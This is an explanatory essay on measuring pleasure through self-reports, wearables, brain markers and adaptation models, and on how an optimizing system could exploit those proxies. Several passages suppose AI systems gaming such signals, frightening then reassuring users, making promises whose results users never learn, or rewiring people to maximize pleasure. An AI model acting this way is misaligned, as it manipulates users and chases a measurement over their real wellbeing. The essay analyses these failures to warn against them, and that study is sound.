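People may misread their own arousal too. Dutton and Aron (1974), in *Some Evidence for Heightened Sexual Attraction Under Conditions of High Anxiety*, had an attractive female interviewer approach men on a frightening suspension bridge or a bridge that was not frightening. The men wrote short stories about ambiguous pictures, and she offered her phone number in case they wanted to talk further. Nine of the 18 men who took the number on the suspension bridge called her, compared with two of the 16 on the other bridge.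 Men on the suspension bridge also wrote stories with more sexual content. With a male interviewer, neither measure differed significantly between bridges.

Dutton and Aron proposed that the men mistook some of their fear for attraction. The experiment became a textbook classic, but its main behavioural result is based on 11 phone calls. *Classical Theories of Emotion* classes the bridge as a quasi-independent variable, meaning the researchers did not assign men to bridges at random. Men who choose to cross a swaying bridge may also be more willing to phone a stranger.

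The theory behind the explanation, that an emotion is arousal plus an interpretation of it, also has weak early support. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) examines a follow-up study in which volunteers received adrenaline, a placebo or the drug chlorpromazine before watching a film. The difference between adrenaline and placebo was in the predicted direction but not significant, although the experimenters presented it as support for the theory.

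If misattribution happens even occasionally, checking a sensor against a rating becomes less reliable. An assistant that alarmed people and then reassured them could raise both their heart rates and their ratings of the assistant, and the agreement between the two would seem to confirm the ratings.

### How well wearables predict feelings

*egoEMOTION* (2025) recorded people doing real-world tasks while they wore body sensors and camera glasses. Its models predicted whether people's own ratings of arousal and valence were high or low, and the researchers tested each model on someone whose data it had not trained on.

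| Input | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Heart, skin conductance and breathing | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| All sensors, including the glasses | 0.78 | 0.77 |

After accounting for chance, the body sensors predicted arousal and valence about equally well. They covered 33 percent of the distance from chance to a perfect score of 1 for arousal and 31 percent for valence. Their raw scores were higher for arousal, but so was the score from guessing. So this dataset does not support the claim that wearables can predict arousal but not valence. The glasses added much more for valence, and their motion sensor alone scored 0.75, higher than the three body sensors together. Head movement may reveal what someone is doing, such as playing a game, and some activities are more pleasant than others. A model that relies on this could fail for someone who is bored by the game.

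Results from other studies vary widely. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) tested arousal predictions on people whose data was not used to train the models. A simple statistical model was right 54 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the sensors, while a more flexible one was right 69 to 79 percent of the time, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of sensors. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), people watched film clips under controlled conditions, and the best model reached only 53.4 percent accuracy for arousal and 53.0 percent for four classes of emotion. Skin conductance alone reached 51.1 percent on the four classes, so adding the heart recording gained about two points.

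Such figures don't show how much accuracy is lost outside the laboratory, because the studies used different sensors, classes and scores. The results from controlled film clips were not especially good either. In daily life, movement adds a clear difficulty. *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life* recorded people's heart activity for seven days while they reported their feelings. They felt happier and more enthusiastic when the balance of heart rhythms suggested sympathetic dominance, whereas some earlier work had linked pleasant feelings to parasympathetic activity. Physical activity shifted the heart rhythms in the same direction, and it can also improve mood. A system could raise this signal by getting people to take walks, which might do them good, but running to catch a train would raise it in much the same way.

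### Where the labels come from

A model that predicts happiness from heartbeats has to be trained on heartbeat data labeled for happiness. In *egoEMOTION*, participants supplied the labels by rating themselves. Using a sensor doesn't remove the faults of self-ratings, because training rewards the model for reproducing the ratings, faults included. If ratings correlate with liking at 0.7, and the model's output correlates with ratings at 0.6, then the output correlates with liking at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, assuming the model picks up liking only through what the ratings record.

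Some researchers instead label a recording by the emotion they meant to produce. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* describes the usual procedure, in which scientists begin with categories such as anger and sadness, choose clips likely to evoke typical cases of each, and train a classifier to tell the responses apart. This avoids questionnaires, but it labels viewers of a comedy clip as amused even if they found it tiresome.

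*FEEL* (2026), a benchmark for how well such models generalize across datasets, describes low arousal as covering both peacefulness and boredom, so a model could predict that label perfectly without distinguishing the two.

### A joy detector and an optimizer

A made-up example shows what happens when a system optimizes such a signal. Suppose a detector reports joy whenever arousal is high. It reports joy in 80 percent of joyful moments, 80 percent of tense ones and 10 percent of calm ones. Some people enjoy suspense, so "tense" here means only the moments they do not enjoy. The detector's designers test it on 1,000 moments at a pleasant party. An entertainment system then uses the number of joy reports as its reward and learns that suspense increases that number.

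| | Joyful | Tense | Calm | Reports of joy | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the party | 300 | 50 | 650 | 240 + 40 + 65 = 345 | 70% |
| After optimization | 100 | 600 | 300 | 80 + 480 + 30 = 590 | 14% |

The reward has risen by 71 percent while joy has fallen by two thirds. The detector has not changed, and its hit rate is still 80 percent. But its false-alarm rate, the share of joyless moments it labels as joy, has risen from 15 percent (105 of 700) to 57 percent (510 of 900), because the joyless moments are now mostly tense instead of calm.

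Designers who corrected for the old false-alarm rate would be even further from the truth. If J is the number of joyful moments, they would solve

0.80J + 0.15(1,000 − J) = 590

and conclude that J had risen from 300 to about 677. The correction works at the party and fails afterwards because an error rate measured in one setting describes that setting as well as the detector. The designers would need to test the detector on the kinds of moments that the optimizer now produces, and to ask people how they felt.

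### A bodily reward that stood for danger

Arousal works better as a target when a designer wants to detect threat. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used a bodily signal to teach a simulated car to drive. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about 20 minutes with a sensor on one finger. When someone is startled or anxious, blood moves away from the extremities and the pulse in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the pulse began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

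McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse from the view through the windscreen. The car then learned from a mixture of two rewards:

total reward = w × task reward + (1 − w) × predicted pulse

The task reward was for speed, distance or reaching a goal, with a penalty for crashing. A larger predicted pulse meant a calmer driver, so it received a higher reward. The pulse has an advantage over learning from crashes alone because it gives feedback at every moment, including just before a mistake.

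The car learned fastest with a mixture of the pulse and task rewards, for example at w = 0.25. That setting also beat a reward based on the exact distance to the nearest wall, perhaps because the pulse reflected other dangers, such as taking a turn too fast. With the pulse reward alone (w = 0), the car stayed safe by hardly moving. In another version, the car began with only the pulse reward and gradually switched to the task reward, and it learned early not to crash.

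No human sat in the car while it learned, so it could reduce predicted stress only by avoiding scenes that the network associated with stress. An assistant that reads its user's pulse can also act on the user directly. It can frighten people if its designers reward high arousal. If they reward low arousal, it can bore people, which is a more serious version of the failure that left the car nearly motionless.

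### Detecting distress

The same signals can be useful when a system isn't rewarded for changing them. A wearable might detect a possible panic attack, or a game might offer a break when a player's pulse suggests alarm. Such a system needs only to detect that something may be wrong and ask the person about it, without measuring how happy they are.

Asking the wearer matters because real distress is rare. Suppose a wearer is in distress for 10 of 1,000 hours, and a detector catches 9 of them but also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 990 hours. It will raise 99 false alarms, so about one alert in 12 will be real. If a motion sensor removes two thirds of the false alarms by recognizing exercise, about one alert in five will be real. That is accurate enough for the device to discreetly ask "Are you all right?" but not to call an ambulance.

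A developer can also use arousal to check another measure. If an update makes people stay longer and raises their skin conductance, but they report no more pleasure than before, they may be staying because of suspense or craving. The developer should not reward the system for reducing the number of cases this check flags, since it could do that by discouraging people from anything exciting, including things they enjoy.

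## Neural markers of pleasure

Heart rate and sweating are poor guides to pleasure partly because they also respond to many other things happening in the body. Pleasure arises in the brain, so a measurement taken there might have fewer competing explanations. It would also avoid the distortions that politeness and faulty memory introduce into self-reports. Whether brain activity is a better target depends on whether researchers have found activity that tracks liking, and on what else can produce the same activity.

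### Dopamine, brain regions and trained patterns

The candidates are dopamine release, activity in particular regions, and patterns of activity that a computer has learned to associate with pleasant experience.

Dopamine is the best-known candidate and probably the weakest. In rodents it drives wanting, and *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes human results that mostly agree. People with Parkinson's disease have lost much of their dopamine but still give sweet tastes normal ratings. When a drug such as amphetamine releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the size of the surge correlates more closely with how much people want the drug than with how much they like it. Some patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors start gambling or shopping compulsively, typically without reporting intense pleasure. Even Roy Wise, who had argued that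 dopamine was the source of pleasure, wrote in 2008 that pleasure "is not a necessary correlate of dopamine elevations". The music experiment with levodopa suggests that dopamine does contribute to pleasure in people, so the question is not entirely closed.

Brain scans offer better candidates for markers of pleasure. Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. Food, sex, music and the sight of loved ones activate an overlapping set of regions, including the nucleus accumbens and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Berridge and Kringelbach single out the middle front part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. When people eat a lot of one food, its taste becomes less pleasant while the taste of other foods does not, and activity in this area changes accordingly. This is a demanding test because the food stays the same and only the pleasure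 changes.

But brain activity can track pleasure without producing it. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of patients. As far as anyone could tell, these patients kept most of their capacity for pleasure. Some children born with almost no cortex smile and giggle when people play with them. Prefrontal activity may therefore belong to a later step, such as judging or remembering a pleasant event. An AI system that learned to trigger this step directly could raise the measurement without changing the pleasure.

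### Separate signals in the rat ventral pallidum

*Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry* (Smith, Berridge and Aldridge, 2011) reports recordings from individual neurons in the ventral pallidum, which contains one of the liking hotspots, made to find separate signals for liking, wanting and prediction. Rats first learned that two cues always came in the same order before a taste of sugar. The early cue already predicted the sugar, so the neurons' response to it mainly reflected learning. The late cue came just before the sugar, when wanting was strongest. The researchers then injected a drug into the nucleus accumbens, which sends signals to the pallidum.

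| Drug | Firing at the early cue (prediction) | Firing at the late cue (wanting) | Firing and facial reactions at the sugar (liking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid-stimulating | No change | Increased | Increased |
| Dopamine-stimulating | No change | Increased | No change |

Some neurons tracked only the increase in liking and others only the increase in wanting. A third group tracked both, but fired in a faster pattern for wanting than for liking. So the brain contains signals that distinguish wanting from liking, at least for sugar in rats, and an electrode beside the right neurons could detect them.

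An fMRI scanner could not easily do the same. Each point in its image combines the activity of many neurons over several seconds, which would blend neighbouring groups and blur the difference between fast and slow firing. Both drugs might make the pallidum look more active. The researchers knew which neurons signalled liking only because they compared the firing with the rats' facial expressions. In people, researchers usually have to check a neural marker against ratings, as they do with wearables.

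### Decoding chocolate and chilli

In *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to read pleasantness from human brain scans. Fifty-eight people lay in a scanner while a tube delivered liquid chocolate or capsaicin (the substance that makes chillies burn) into their mouths. They rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt throughout each 14.5-minute scan.

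The researchers started with 48 regions that earlier studies had linked to pleasure or pain. In seven of them, including the amygdala and parts of the insula and prefrontal cortex, activity predicted the ratings for both chocolate and capsaicin. The researchers trained two models on these regions. The valence model predicted where a rating fell between unpleasant and pleasant. The intensity model predicted only how strong the feeling was, so delicious chocolate and painful capsaicin both counted as high.

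The table gives the average correlation between each person's predicted and actual ratings. The researchers tested the models on people left out of the training data, and then on a separate group.

| Model | Original study (58 people) | New group (62 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Valence | 0.11 | 0.10 |

All four correlations are reliably above zero, so the scans contain some information about valence. But a correlation of 0.10 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in a person's ratings. A simpler model that only distinguished chocolate from capsaicin was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Lee and colleagues aimed to locate information in the brain, not to build the most accurate predictor. They suggest that larger samples and other statistical methods could improve the results, though using all 48 regions did not.

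Intensity was easier to decode than valence, and the signal for it was more widespread. Even activity outside the 48 regions predicted intensity, with a correlation of 0.14, but it did not reliably predict valence. Mistaking an intensity signal for pleasure would be a serious problem for a designer, because participants rated capsaicin as more unpleasant than they rated chocolate pleasant. A system rewarded for intensity would therefore earn more reward by giving them capsaicin than chocolate.

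The nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum were among the 48 regions, but neither region's activity significantly predicted the chocolate ratings. Berridge and Kringelbach estimate that the human equivalent of a rodent hotspot might be about a cubic centimetre if hotspots scale with brain size. A scanner can resolve a region of that size, but it might still miss the signal if neurons with different roles lie close together.

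### Reverse inference

To use any of these signals as a measure, a designer has to reason from brain activity back to a feeling. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. Most experiments establish only that pleasure comes with a certain activity, which leaves open how often the activity occurs without pleasure. By Bayes' rule,

odds of pleasure given the activity = prior odds × P(activity | pleasure) / P(activity | no pleasure)

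If a pattern of brain activity occurs in 60 percent of pleasant moments and 20 percent of other moments, observing it triples the odds of pleasure, which raises an initial probability of 50 percent to 75 percent. Observing it provides no evidence of pleasure if it occurs in 60 percent of both.

For many well-known regions, that ratio may be close to one. *Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* summarizes a meta-analysis that compared three accounts of how the brain represents pleasant and unpleasant feelings. In the first, a single system's activity rises and falls with valence. In the second, each kind of feeling has its own system. In the third, both draw on the same flexible set of regions. The results clearly favoured the third account, and the shared regions include the ventral striatum, the amygdala and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Arousal may explain some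 of the overlap, since strong feelings of either kind are arousing.

Recordings from neurons are also ambiguous measures of pleasure. *Differential recruitment of ventral pallidal e-types by behaviorally salient stimuli* (Hegedüs, Heckenast and Hangya, 2021) reports that 48 percent of recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of mice responded to reward, while 54 percent responded to punishment. *Ventral Pallidum Cholinergic Neurons Respond to Reward and Signal Reward Value* (Gannon, Setara and colleagues, 2026) reports that cholinergic neurons in the same structure responded less when the researchers diluted the reward, as a liking signal should. But these neurons responded more after the animals had already eaten some of the reward, when fullness would normally reduce liking. A designer who had run only the dilution test would have thought their activity was a good marker of liking.

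In one human experiment, only the superior parietal lobule, toward the back of the head, had activity that rose steadily from unpleasant to pleasant. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* notes that other researchers have linked this region to the mental number line. Its activity may therefore have reflected a position on a scale instead of a feeling.

Murata and Berridge found that three drugs, one of them an opioid, raised rats' liking reactions to sugar to between 173 and 198 percent of their usual level when injected into the new hotspot in the olfactory tubercle. Injecting the opioid a millimetre or two to the side cut them to 61 percent. In separate rats, they counted recently active cells across the brain after injecting the opioid into the hotspot. Two other liking hotspots seemed more active, but neither increase remained significant after correction for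 the 22 regions tested. The increase that did remain significant was in the ventral tegmental area, the source of many of the dopamine neurons in the wanting circuit. Someone who saw only this activity map might have concluded that the drug had increased wanting.

### Signal without pleasure, and pleasure without a reason

The ratio in Bayes' rule, which compares how likely the neural activity is with pleasure and without it, holds only for the situations that researchers have sampled. An AI system rewarded for the activity will search for other situations that trigger it.

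Without scanning its users, a company could scan volunteers as they watched videos, train a model to predict their brain activity, and generate whatever video had the highest predicted response. If a marker correlates with pleasantness across videos at 0.10, the figure for valence in Lee and colleagues' new group, and both are normally distributed, the video that scores highest on the marker out of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the marker but only about 0.3 above average on pleasantness. This calculation includes only the regressional Goodhart effect. It assumes that the model predicts the marker perfectly and that the correlation still holds for the most unusual video in the set.

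An AI system can fail by raising a neural marker of pleasure without producing pleasure. This happens when the marker only correlates with pleasure, or with something that often accompanies it, and the system finds another way to raise the marker. A better marker would reduce the problem, and a perfect one would remove it.

Even if a neural marker measured pleasure perfectly, a system that could act on the cause of pleasure could make someone feel delighted when nothing good had happened to them. The measurement would be correct, and the person would really like what they were experiencing. Whether anything had gone wrong would depend on what matters in a life besides how it feels.

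Words and pictures can sometimes produce pleasure of this sort too. *The importance of context* describes an experiment in which volunteers rated moderate pain as pleasant when the alternative was intense pain. Their ventromedial prefrontal cortex was also more active than when the same stimulus came without the worse alternative. The relief was presumably real, and the ratings and scans agreed. An assistant that alarmed its users and then reassured them might therefore give them real pleasure, not just arousal that they mistook for pleasure.

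### What people with electrodes reported

Direct brain stimulation comes closest to fully testing both failures, because it lets an experimenter change neural activity without changing the person's surroundings. The table lists what the subjects did and what they are known to have felt.

| Subject | Site of the electrode | Behaviour | Reported feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats, from 1953 | In or near the nucleus accumbens, and later the lateral hypothalamus | Pressed a lever up to thousands of times an hour | None, since rats cannot report |
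| Man known as B-19, 1972 | Septal area and nucleus accumbens | Pressed avidly and protested when staff took the device away | Pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal, according to his psychiatrist |
| Woman with chronic pain, 1986 | Thalamus | Used the stimulator all day | Erotic sensations, and later anxiety and a sense of unreality |
| Man with Parkinson's disease, 2005 | Subthalamic nucleus | Switched the device on and off | A "morphine like" sensation that he enjoyed |
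| Patients with depression, 2008 | Nucleus accumbens | Formed sudden plans | No pleasure |

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered brain self-stimulation after noticing that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received an electrical current to its brain. Hungry rats would ignore food to press a lever that delivered the current, and Olds called the stimulated sites "pleasure centers". But lever pressing measures wanting. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that Olds's last publication, in 1977, left open whether the rats felt anything like pleasure.

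People can say whether brain stimulation feels good, but the early reports are hard to interpret. The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in B-19, a 24-year-old man with depression, and used them to try to change his sexual orientation, which researchers now recognize as unethical. Heath described the stimulation as pleasurable, but Berridge and Kringelbach found no quotation in which B-19 called it pleasant and no account of him looking pleased. The stimulation made him want sex more but did not satisfy him. An earlier report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, had already concluded that people will frequently stimulate some sites for reasons other than pleasure.

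The patients with depression provide the clearest case of wanting without liking. Most could not tell whether the current was on. One man in Cologne noticed no change when doctors switched it on, but said he had never seen the city's cathedral and planned to go soon. He went the next day. A woman said she wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years. The outings may have done both of them good, but if a designer had used activity at that site to measure pleasure, the stimulation would have raised the score while the patients felt nothing.

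The 1986 case is different because the woman did report pleasure. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old patient whose electrode produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length. She found that continuous stimulation at three quarters of the maximum strengthened the feeling, though short bursts at full strength never led to orgasm. She stopped washing regularly, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. She sometimes begged to have her access limited, then soon demanded the device back. Over the last two years of compulsive use, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

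An AI system rewarded for either the patient's use of the stimulator or her early reports of pleasure would have kept the current on. Her physical signs would not have revealed the problem either. During stimulation her pupils widened and her vital signs rose, as they might in pleasure, but her level of the stress hormone cortisol also rose. Her own request for limits was the best evidence that something was wrong, and it fits a conflict between wanting the stimulation and a considered wish to limit it. The case report does not establish how much she was still enjoying the stimulation by then.

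Berridge and Kringelbach caution that people in any of these reports may have mistaken wanting for pleasure, since strong wanting can feel like eager anticipation and they may never have felt it separately from liking. The two researchers suspect that this happened with many so-called pleasure electrodes, but accept that some may have produced real pleasure. They do not doubt that stimulation can relieve pain or distress, and one of them has seen it bring dramatic relief to patients with chronic pain.

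### Neurofeedback and closed-loop stimulation

People can be trained to change a neural marker without surgery. In 2016 Kazuhisa Shibata and co-workers used decoded neurofeedback, in which a program learns to recognize a pattern of brain activity and then rewards a person for producing it. They scanned people rating faces and identified patterns in the cingulate cortex, near the brain's midline, that went with higher or lower ratings. The participants then looked at faces they had rated as neutral while trying to enlarge an on-screen disc, which grew as their brain activity came closer to the target pattern. Their ratings of those faces rose after training toward the high-rating pattern and fell after training toward the low-rating pattern.

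The experiment shows more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the brain activity and the ratings then changed too. If an assistant did the same thing, it is less clear which kind of failure that would be. The training may have changed only how people judged the faces, so that the signal and the ratings changed without any change in pleasure. Or people may have enjoyed looking at the faces more, even though the faces were the same. Asking them to rate the faces again could not show which had happened, because the training had changed the ratings themselves.

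Doctors have also used activity in the brain to decide when to stimulate it. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues reported on a woman whose severe depression had not been relieved by other treatments. Over several days of recording and stimulation, they found a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and a site where stimulation eased them. An implanted device then delivered a short burst of stimulation whenever it detected the pattern. Her depression improved quickly and the improvement lasted, but a single case can't establish whether the method works for other patients.

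Like a wearable that only detects distress, this device did not have to measure happiness. The researchers judged the treatment by her depression scores, and the device was not rewarded for changing its signal. A learning system that tried every possible stimulation to make the signal as rare as possible might have found one that eliminated the signal but left her depressed.

### The pleasure-maximizing machine

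Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagined a machine with almost unlimited power that pursues its goal exactly as its designers wrote it. They argued that if the goal were pleasure, the outcome would depend on the definition:

- If pleasure means any reward signal, in a brain or a computer, the machine could build trillions of tiny minds and run each one's signal up to the highest number it can hold.
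- If pleasure means the "gloss" that liking hotspots add to a sensation, the machine could alter people's brains so that every sensation carries as much gloss as possible. It could also choose one sensation that is easy to supply, such as lying still on the ground.

They also considered a machine that satisfies desires. They took desire to depend on the brain's dopamine system, so this goal is closer to wanting. It might be easier for the machine to rewire people to desire nothing except lying quietly than to build a world that satisfies their current desires.

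The hotspot experiments fit the idea that pleasure is a gloss added to an experience. Murata and Berridge saw no liking reactions between the drug injection and the arrival of the sugar, so the drug increased the rats' response to a taste but did not produce that response on its own. A machine that produced pleasure through such a hotspot would therefore also have to supply an experience to enhance, though a trickle of sugar water might be enough.

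Muehlhauser and Helm concluded from people's dislike of these worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value. A hedonist can reply that the second world is not a failure, because the people on the ground are enjoying themselves as much as anyone can. We recoil because we picture the boredom and helplessness we would feel in their place, but they feel neither. Our intuitions also come from a world in which someone lying motionless usually needs help, so they may be unreliable when nobody does.

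This reply has some force, because an intuition about what people value does not prove that they are right to value it. Critics of hedonism can answer that their objection still holds when the case is understood correctly. Someone may accept that life on the ground would feel wonderful and still refuse it, because they want to raise their children and know what is happening in the world. The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experience they liked, prompts the same refusal.

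The hedonist's reply defends pleasure without a reason, but not a signal without pleasure. Hedonists have more reason than anyone to fear such a signal, because if the trillions of tiny minds feel nothing, then on the hedonist's own view the machine has used up everything of value and produced none. A hedonist doesn't have to approve of the 1986 stimulator either, because the years of anxiety count against the earlier pleasure. The two sides disagree about what to do with a perfect marker, but existing markers have a valence correlation of about 0.10, so both sides have reason to refuse to let a machine maximize them.

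## Adaptation and escalating stimulation

Even if a measure tracked liking perfectly and offered no loopholes, an AI system optimizing it would run into adaptation, people's tendency to get used to things. A new sofa gives more pleasure in its first week than in its fiftieth. To keep liking high, the system would have to counteract adaptation, and several ways of doing so are harmful.

### A model of full adaptation

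In a simple model, liking is the difference between the current stimulus, s, and a baseline, b, which represents what the person is used to. After each step, the baseline moves a fraction a of the way toward the stimulus:

liking = s − b

new b = b + a(s − b)

With a = 0.1, a constant stimulus loses a tenth of its remaining effect at each step, so liking halves in about seven steps. To hold liking at 1, starting from a baseline of zero, the system has to raise the stimulus by 0.1 at each step. After 100 steps, the baseline is 10 and the stimulus is 11, up from 1.

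The second equation also limits how much liking is possible in total. At every step the baseline rises by a times that step's liking, so

total liking = (final baseline − initial baseline) / a

If the stimulus can never exceed 10, neither can the baseline, and total liking can never exceed 100, whatever the schedule of stimuli. Average liking is therefore at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps and at most 0.01 over 10,000. If the system held liking at 1 for 100 steps and then withdrew the stimulus, liking would fall to −10 at the next step. As the baseline returned to zero, the unpleasant steps would add up to −100 and cancel all the earlier pleasure.

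An optimizer facing this limit can escalate the stimulus, lower the baseline or change how the person adapts. Escalation might mean more extreme videos or more extravagant praise, and it works only until the optimizer reaches the strongest stimulus it can deliver.

Depriving a person to lower their baseline doesn't raise a measure that covers their whole life, because the measure also counts the deprivation. But most products measure only their own sessions. Suppose an app delivers a stimulus of 10 at every other step and the person gets 0 in between. Liking settles at 5.26 in each session and −5.26 in each gap. The person's average liking is then zero, but the app records 5.26 indefinitely. If the stimulus in the gaps fell to −5, for example because the person had stopped seeing friends, the app's score would rise to 7.89.

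Changing adaptation itself means reducing a. If a fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the limit on total liking would rise from 100 to 1,000. A drug or an implant might reduce a, as might anything that stopped people from remembering what they had already had.

### When adaptation is incomplete

These conclusions depend on the assumption that people adapt completely. Suppose instead that only part of the baseline counts against the stimulus:

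liking = s − kb, with k between 0 and 1

The baseline still catches up with a constant stimulus, but liking then settles at (1 − k)s instead of zero. Escalation also eventually ends. The table shows the stimulus strength needed to hold liking at 1 when a = 0.1.

| k | Share of the first pleasure that lasts | Stimulus needed after 100 steps | Stimulus needed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | No limit |
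| 0.8 | 20% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 2 |

A designer therefore needs to know k for each thing a system can offer. If k is close to 1, the system can provide only passing pleasure. If k is 0.5, doubling the stimulus once is enough to keep liking at its original level.

### Momentary happiness and expectations

One of the best-tested models of short-term happiness gives expectations a similar role to the baseline. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned 26 people while they made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation that fitted best was

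happiness at t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The sums run over all the choices so far, j = 1 to t. CR is the sure amount, if the person took it. EV is the average payoff of a chosen gamble, and RPE, the reward prediction error, is the actual outcome minus that average. The baseline mood of the person is w₀, and the other w's are weights. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less.

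The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so winning a pound five choices ago had only about 8 percent of the effect of winning one just now. On average, the equation explained 47 percent of the variation in a person's ratings. Participants finished with more money, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, which was not a significant change. In a phone version, 18,420 unpaid players gave more than 200,000 ratings. Rutledge and colleagues split the players into 92 groups, and all three event weights were positive in every group. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck and colleagues, 2021), a preregistered replication, mostly confirmed the results, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

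In the original experiment, surprises had a larger weight than expectations (w₃ > w₂). A completely unexpected pound adds w₃ to happiness, while a pound from a gamble that pays exactly what the person expected adds w₂. If a surprising reward becomes fully expected, it therefore keeps w₂/w₃ of its effect, which corresponds to 1 − k in the model of incomplete adaptation. This is an analogy, because participants saw the odds on a screen and the experiment did not follow them as they got used to anything over months.

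An optimizer could exploit the gap between the two weights. For a gamble that pays R, the two terms add up to

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

Lower expectations therefore leave people happier once they know the outcome. Rutledge and colleagues give the example of an airline that has to announce a one-hour delay. If it first warns of a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, the model predicts that the news will make the average passenger happier overall. With made-up weights of w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 2 per hour, an unexpected one-hour delay changes happiness by −2. After the warning, passengers expect a three-hour delay on average, so learning that it is one hour gives −3 + 2 × 2 = +1, even though the flight is just as late. Until they learn this, however, passengers are at −3, and Rutledge and colleagues add that such a warning might well have other bad consequences for the airline.

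Raising expectations can also make people happier if they never learn the result. In another version of the experiment, half of the chosen gambles ended without showing the outcome, and favourable gambles still made people happier. A system could use this by making promises whose results the user never learns, such as saying that a job application it has just polished is bound to impress.

It is less clear which surprises matter. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Participants' happiness depended on surprises about whether a choice was rewarded, which helped them learn which choices were good, and not on the size of the reward. A system that optimized happiness ratings might therefore offer a stream of small successes that felt like progress, as many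 games do, instead of something more valuable.

### Why getting used to things is useful

If adaptation only took pleasure away, removing it might look like a kindness. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to ask what it might be good for. Their simulated agents learned by trial and error to find food in a small grid of squares. The designer wanted each agent to collect as much food as possible, but could choose the reward that the agent learned from:

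reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the food obtained, Q is what the agent has come to expect from that action, and ρ is a fixed aspiration level. The second term represents habituation and the third represents comparison with a standard. The weights are unrelated to those in the happiness equation.

In a grid where the food stayed in one place, agents that learned only from comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,097 units on average, and agents that learned only from the food itself collected 1,322. Comparison helped because, with an aspiration of 0.9, an empty square gave a reward of −0.9, so the agent moved on to squares it had not yet tried. An agent without aspirations rated visited and unvisited empty squares equally and wandered at random.

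Habituation helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents that learned only from the food collected 840 units, those that used comparison collected 2,669, and those that used both comparison and habituation collected 2,846. An agent that never gets used to a good place comes to value it so highly that it stays long after the food has gone.

Dubey and colleagues treated the agent's internal reward as a rough stand-in for its happiness. Agents with very low aspirations or expectations were happy but performed badly. For an agent with an aspiration of −0.1, even an empty square exceeds its aspiration, so it will most likely never find the food. The most successful agents were moderately unhappy. In a task where payoffs drifted constantly, the best strategy was to keep raising the aspiration level, which earned more reward but made the agent steadily less satisfied.

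These agents are far simpler than people, and Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of happiness blurs liking and wanting. Agents can also be made to explore without dissatisfaction. In one of the tasks, a standard algorithm that seeks out uncertain options did better than any of the dissatisfied agents. But the simulations suggest that contentment can have a drawback that a measure of liking would not detect. If an assistant made its user content with everything, the user might stop noticing that a job or a relationship had gone bad.

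### How far people adapt

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral, as if on a "hedonic treadmill". This is the full-adaptation model, with k = 1. A 1978 study by Brickman and two colleagues seemed to support it. Lottery winners were no happier than other people, and people with paraplegia were not much less happy.

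In *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), Diener, Lucas and Scollon recalculated the difference for the people with spinal cord injuries and got about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. The 1978 study also had no record of how happy anyone had been beforehand. Panel studies avoid this problem by surveying the same people every year. The table compares the panel results that Diener, Lucas and Scollon reviewed with two further analyses. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, by Clark, Diener and colleagues, used 20 waves of a German survey, and *Back to Baseline in Britain* (2012) used 18 waves of a British one.

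| Event | Diener and colleagues | Clark and colleagues | *Back to Baseline in Britain* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Brief rise, then a return to baseline on average | Consistent with full adaptation | Rapid, full adaptation |
| Widowhood | About eight years, and not quite complete | Consistent with full adaptation | Rapid, full adaptation |
| Divorce | Lasting change | Consistent with full adaptation | Rapid, full adaptation |
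| Unemployment | Lasting change | Little adaptation among men | Not rapid and complete |
| Disability | Little adaptation over seven years | | |

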